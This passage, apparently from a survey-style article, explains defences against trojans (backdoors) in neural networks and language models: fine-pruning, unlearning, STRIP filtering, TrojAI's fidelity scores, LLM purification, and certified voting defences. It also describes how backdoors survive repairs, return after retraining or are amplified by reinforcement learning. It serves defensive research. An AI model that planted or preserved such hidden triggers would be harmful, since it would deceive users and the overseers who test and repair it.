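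Some of these methods come with proofs. A client that only needs computing power can choose the random numbers itself and require proof that the trainer used them. This blocks the random-feature trojan, but doesn't help a client that also depends on the trainer's expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. If the correct answers change only gradually from one input to the next, smoothing cancels small triggers whatever the attacker did to the model. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger.

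Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove some trojans without detecting them or looking inside the model. Their method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. Suppose the right answer is a linear function of the input, with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs is completely random on its own, so neither is likely to contain a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 paper provides efficient methods for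 answers that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, but nobody has found such a formula for recognising a stop sign.

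## Removing a trojan or blocking its trigger

When no known formula gives the right answers, defenders have to repair the network or control its inputs. TrojAI took up this work, called mitigation, so that expensive models would not have to be discarded. Mitigation can also help when a detector misses a trojan, because an organisation can apply a cheap enough repair to every model it uses.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states the goal for language models. If τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger added, θ the trojaned model and θ′ the repaired one, then for any answer y

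p(y | τ(x); θ′) ≈ p(y | x; θ) and p(y | x; θ′) ≈ p(y | x; θ)

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent and answer ordinary prompts as before. The paper assumes that the defender knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can measure only how well the repaired model preserves its original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

### Changing the model

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but this can leave a trojan untouched. In the classifier with 101 features, the attacker's extra unit outputs 0 on all clean data. Small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the error on that data, so fine-tuning to reduce the error doesn't alter them.

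In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), the defender therefore runs clean inputs through the network and deletes the least active units before fine-tuning the rest. This would delete the extra unit without lowering clean accuracy. An attacker who expects pruning can build the trojan into units that ordinary pictures also use, but fine-tuning can then change those units. In most of the paper's tests, the combination completely disabled trojans meant to produce a specific wrong answer, whether or not the attacker had prepared for it. It was less effective against a traffic sign trojan that only had to cause any wrong answer, reducing its success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

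A defender who has recovered a trigger by inversion can use it for unlearning, which means retraining the model on clean inputs that have the trigger added but keep their correct labels. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) can remove trojans from text models as well as detect them.

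*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses recovered triggers to repair language models that fill in the words of an answer in any order instead of writing from left to right. The repair needs 512 ordinary prompts but no correct answers, because the model's own responses serve as the training targets. It reduced the average attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.01, while the average score for ordinary answers changed only from 3.57 to 3.56. The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the model so that the trigger hardly changes its first predictions, but this training mostly broke the trojan, reducing its success rate from 0.82 to 0.06.

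Unlearning depends on how accurately the trigger was recovered. When several triggers share a target, inversion may find only one, and the retrained network might still respond to the others.

SEAM, from TrojAI's Indiana University team, removes a trojan without needing its trigger. It first erases both the network's task and the trojan by retraining the network on clean examples with random labels. It then retrains the network on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples, none of which contains the trigger. Reese and colleagues write that SEAM outperformed leading defences on images and text. Newer methods need very little data. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) reports effective repairs of image classifiers with 0.1% of the clean data, which would be 50 pictures from a training set of 50,000.

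### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A defender can also leave the trojan in place and refuse inputs that seem to contain a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with several others and measures how confident the network's predictions remain. A blend of a stop sign and a warning sign should lower a classifier's confidence. If the stop sign has a yellow square that activates a trojan, the classifier will probably still output "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows.

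STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy. For N blended copies, where pₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i on copy n,

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

If a four-class classifier gives each blended copy of a clean picture the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in some order, the entropy is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. If it gives each blended copy of a triggered picture 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. The defender sets a threshold between typical values for clean inputs and suspiciously low ones, and rejects any input whose entropy falls below it.

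The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it works on any architecture, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends it beyond images. But the method relies on the trigger working whatever else the input contains. A class-conditional trigger that affects only stop signs may fail when another picture half hides the sign, and the entropy then looks normal. Checking each input also requires N extra runs of the network.

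Peraton's TrojAI team generalised the idea in two methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP. Both methods disturb clean samples in many ways, record the range of resulting outputs, and reject an input whose outputs fall outside that range. They are more accurate when the defender correctly guesses the kind of trigger, such as a photo filter rather than a polygon.

### Disturbing the trigger

Rejecting an input leaves it unclassified, which is a poor outcome when a car is approaching a stop sign. Input purification tries to make the trigger harmless and then lets the network classify the input as usual. The crudest method is to blur the picture. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it reduces a single pixel of value 1 on a black background to 1/9, but leaves the middle of a large patch unchanged. Boston University's team used blurring in TrojAI's image round and also tried converting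 the picture into frequencies to remove the finest detail. Neither method should do much against a sepia filter, because it changes the colour of the whole picture.

More selective methods find the trigger in the image and paint over it. *TrustVLA* (2026) does this for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The defence cut the trojans' success rate from 99.36–100% to 0.44–24.06%, and the robots completed 60.6–90.8% of their tasks with the trigger in view. In a trial with a real robot arm, the program located the purple block that served as the trigger and painted it out of the image, and the arm resumed its task.

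### Fidelity and TrojAI's mitigation rounds

Any trojan can be removed by wiping the model, so a mitigation score has to count what survives. TrojAI's score is fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/ASR before × accuracy after/accuracy before

If a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.855, it removes 80% of the ASR and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut accuracy to 0.684 would also score 0.76, though few buyers would consider the two repairs equally good. Reese and colleagues leave it to the user to decide how much remaining ASR and how much lost accuracy are acceptable.

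In a mitigation round, NIST gave each team's program a model, and sometimes a few examples, without revealing whether the model had a trojan. The program returned a repaired model, possibly with a filter for its inputs, and NIST ran it on clean and triggered data. The final report gives these results for the image round of June 2024.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
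|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The report's text gives 0.94 for the last fidelity.) PSMA, from SRI, compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on up to 300 clean reference pictures. One version rejects the input if the activity looks wrong, and the other changes the activity to make the network answer correctly. SRI trained both versions on 288 traffic sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, using samples of their triggered images. The high scores therefore apply to trojans much like those in PSMA's training data. In one test, using reference pictures from an unrelated source raised the ASR from 0.18 to 0.29.

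The pruning row shows that a repair can badly damage a model that had no trojan. After pruning, the clean models classified only 51% of ordinary pictures correctly. If a company pruned all 10,000 of its downloaded models this way, it would weaken the ten trojans but ruin thousands of good models.

For the language-model round of late 2024, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The table shows four of the seven submissions on the leaderboard.

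| Submission | ASR after | MMLU after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| Second highest | 0.586 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| The programme's example submission | 0.761 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| Lowest ASR | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0.298 |

The submission with the lowest ASR left its models answering no better than chance, and their trojans still worked 40% of the time. The best fidelity, 0.52, overstates how well the repair worked because the average includes clean models. These have no trojan to remove, so the formula sets their first factor to 1. The MMLU averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. If the best submission did no harm to the clean models, its average fidelity on the trojaned ones was only about 0.16.

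### Repairing a language model without the trigger

Published results have improved considerably since that round. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated which parts of a language model contain a trojan. Language models alternate between attention and small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. They fine-tuned a trojan into a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, then undid the changes piece by piece. Undoing the changes to attention left the trojan working, while undoing those to the MLPs removed it. But they had to restore at least twelve consecutive MLPs, because with fewer, the remaining ones could still activate the trojan. Deleting a handful of suspicious units would therefore not be enough.

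Their repair resembles a vaccination:

1. Make six copies of the suspicious model and plant a different, known trojan in each.
2. Fine-tune six more copies on the same clean data without the poison, and subtract their weights from those of the first six. Whatever trojan the model already had is in both copies and largely cancels out.
3. Score each channel (a group of weights belonging to one unit) by how strongly the planted trojans changed it and how similar the changes were.
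4. Reset the highest-scoring channels and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

The score for channel j is

sⱼ = mean of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · mean of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ))

where Δᵢⱼ is the change that planted trojan i made to the channel, and the second mean covers all pairs of trojans. The table gives the average ASR over five kinds of attack when the defender could change the whole model.

| Target behaviour and model size | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Li and Kim |
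|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers, 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Slanted answers, 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Refusing to answer, 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Refusing to answer, 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

The last row shows that a quarter of triggered prompts could still succeed after the repair. It is also hard to choose in practice how many MLP channels to reset. Li and Kim reset 3% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, but a buyer without the trigger can't measure whether a given share is enough. The similarity term has little effect on the ASR, which in one test was 10.7% with the term and 10.3% without it, though the term preserved slightly more of the model's ability.

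On a test of conversation, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.27 originally, 3.52 with a trojan and 5.68 after the repair. On school mathematics problems, it scored 23.0%, 13.6% and 17.6% at the same three stages. The repair restored much of the performance lost to the trojan, but not all of it. A more careful attacker would have reduced performance less, leaving less for a repair to restore.

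Removing one trojan can weaken others that the defender doesn't know about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines this in models with eight trojans, each triggered by three random words, by removing one trojan at a time and measuring the rest. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the effect to repair models: the defender plants a harmless trojan and then removes it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this procedure in 115 experiments. Planting the harmless trojan erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all of the rest. In models with several trojans, removing one known trojan also disabled 52 of 60 others. This can help a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but the defender can't tell whether the repair has failed on a particular model.

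Adapters allow quicker repairs, because the defender can edit a small set of weights without changing the base model. However, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that fine-tuning a poisoned model through an adapter on clean data is notably ineffective, because the resulting changes are too small to overcome the trojan. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the direction of a trojaned adapter's weights, layer by layer, in under 20 seconds. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes two further methods from October 2026. The first removes the trojan's directions from an adapter, and it reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second works during training, steering any malicious behaviour into a separate block of the model that the developer switches off before release. In most tests, this left an ASR between 0% and 10%.

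### Suppressed or removed?

A repaired model with an ASR of zero may still contain most of its trojan. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, demonstrated this on adapters. They recorded how an adapter's output changed when they added an ending to the prompt, found the main direction u of these changes, and removed it from the adapter's table B:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

Ending with a polite phrase such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction as ending with the trigger, because the adapter amplifies its strongest direction whatever the ending is. The edit took less than five seconds and lowered the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%.

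Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR was back up to between 91.7% and 100% for most of the repairs they tried, including Fine-Pruning, LoRA-Patch and the October method for adapters. A clean model trained on the same examples still had an ASR of 0, so the repaired models had evidently kept something of the trojan in their weights. But after a second pass the clean model also reached 100%, so an attacker who can slip five examples into later training gains little from the old trojan. Fu and Gao's own improved repair held the ASR at 0 after one pass and at 43% after two.

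Later training can strengthen a trojan even when it isn't malicious. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned models to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After this fine-tuning the ASR was at most 0.2%, low enough that the models would have passed any test. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the ASR to between 40% and 98% on the training inputs and between 13% and 30% on new ones. The tool always gave correct answers, so the training rewarded the models for using it.

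Testing the known trigger after a repair shows only that this trigger no longer works on this version of the model. The model may have other triggers. Safety training can also leave a trojan intact while every visible answer improves, as in *Sleeper Agents*. For the undetectable trojans of Goldwasser and colleagues, no efficient search would find a triggered input to test. Reese and colleagues say that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

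### Certified defences

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) observes that attackers who adapted to a defence got past almost all defences supported only by experiments. Certified defences rely on proofs instead. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the model returns each prediction with a certificate that it would have been the same even if someone had changed a certain amount of the training data.

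Voting gives the simplest certificate. Suppose a developer splits the training data into 100 separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes the majority answer. For one picture, 70 classifiers choose the label "stop" and 30 choose "speed limit". Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker needs to change 20 votes to force a tie, so up to 19 poisoned examples can't affect the answer, whatever the trigger looks like.

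Other methods add random noise to mask the poison's effect. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as a single function and adds noise to both the training data and the input. It showed on part of the MNIST digits that this can certify robustness to backdoors, but found existing smoothing methods of limited use. *RAB* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on its own noisy copy of the training set. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides the first certified guarantees against poisoning for models that write text, including agents that call tools.

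None of these certificates covers an attacker who edits the weights after training, and they require more computation as the amount of poison grows. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a trojan. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents could not change the result of a vote, the winning answer would have to lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train more than 500 language models.
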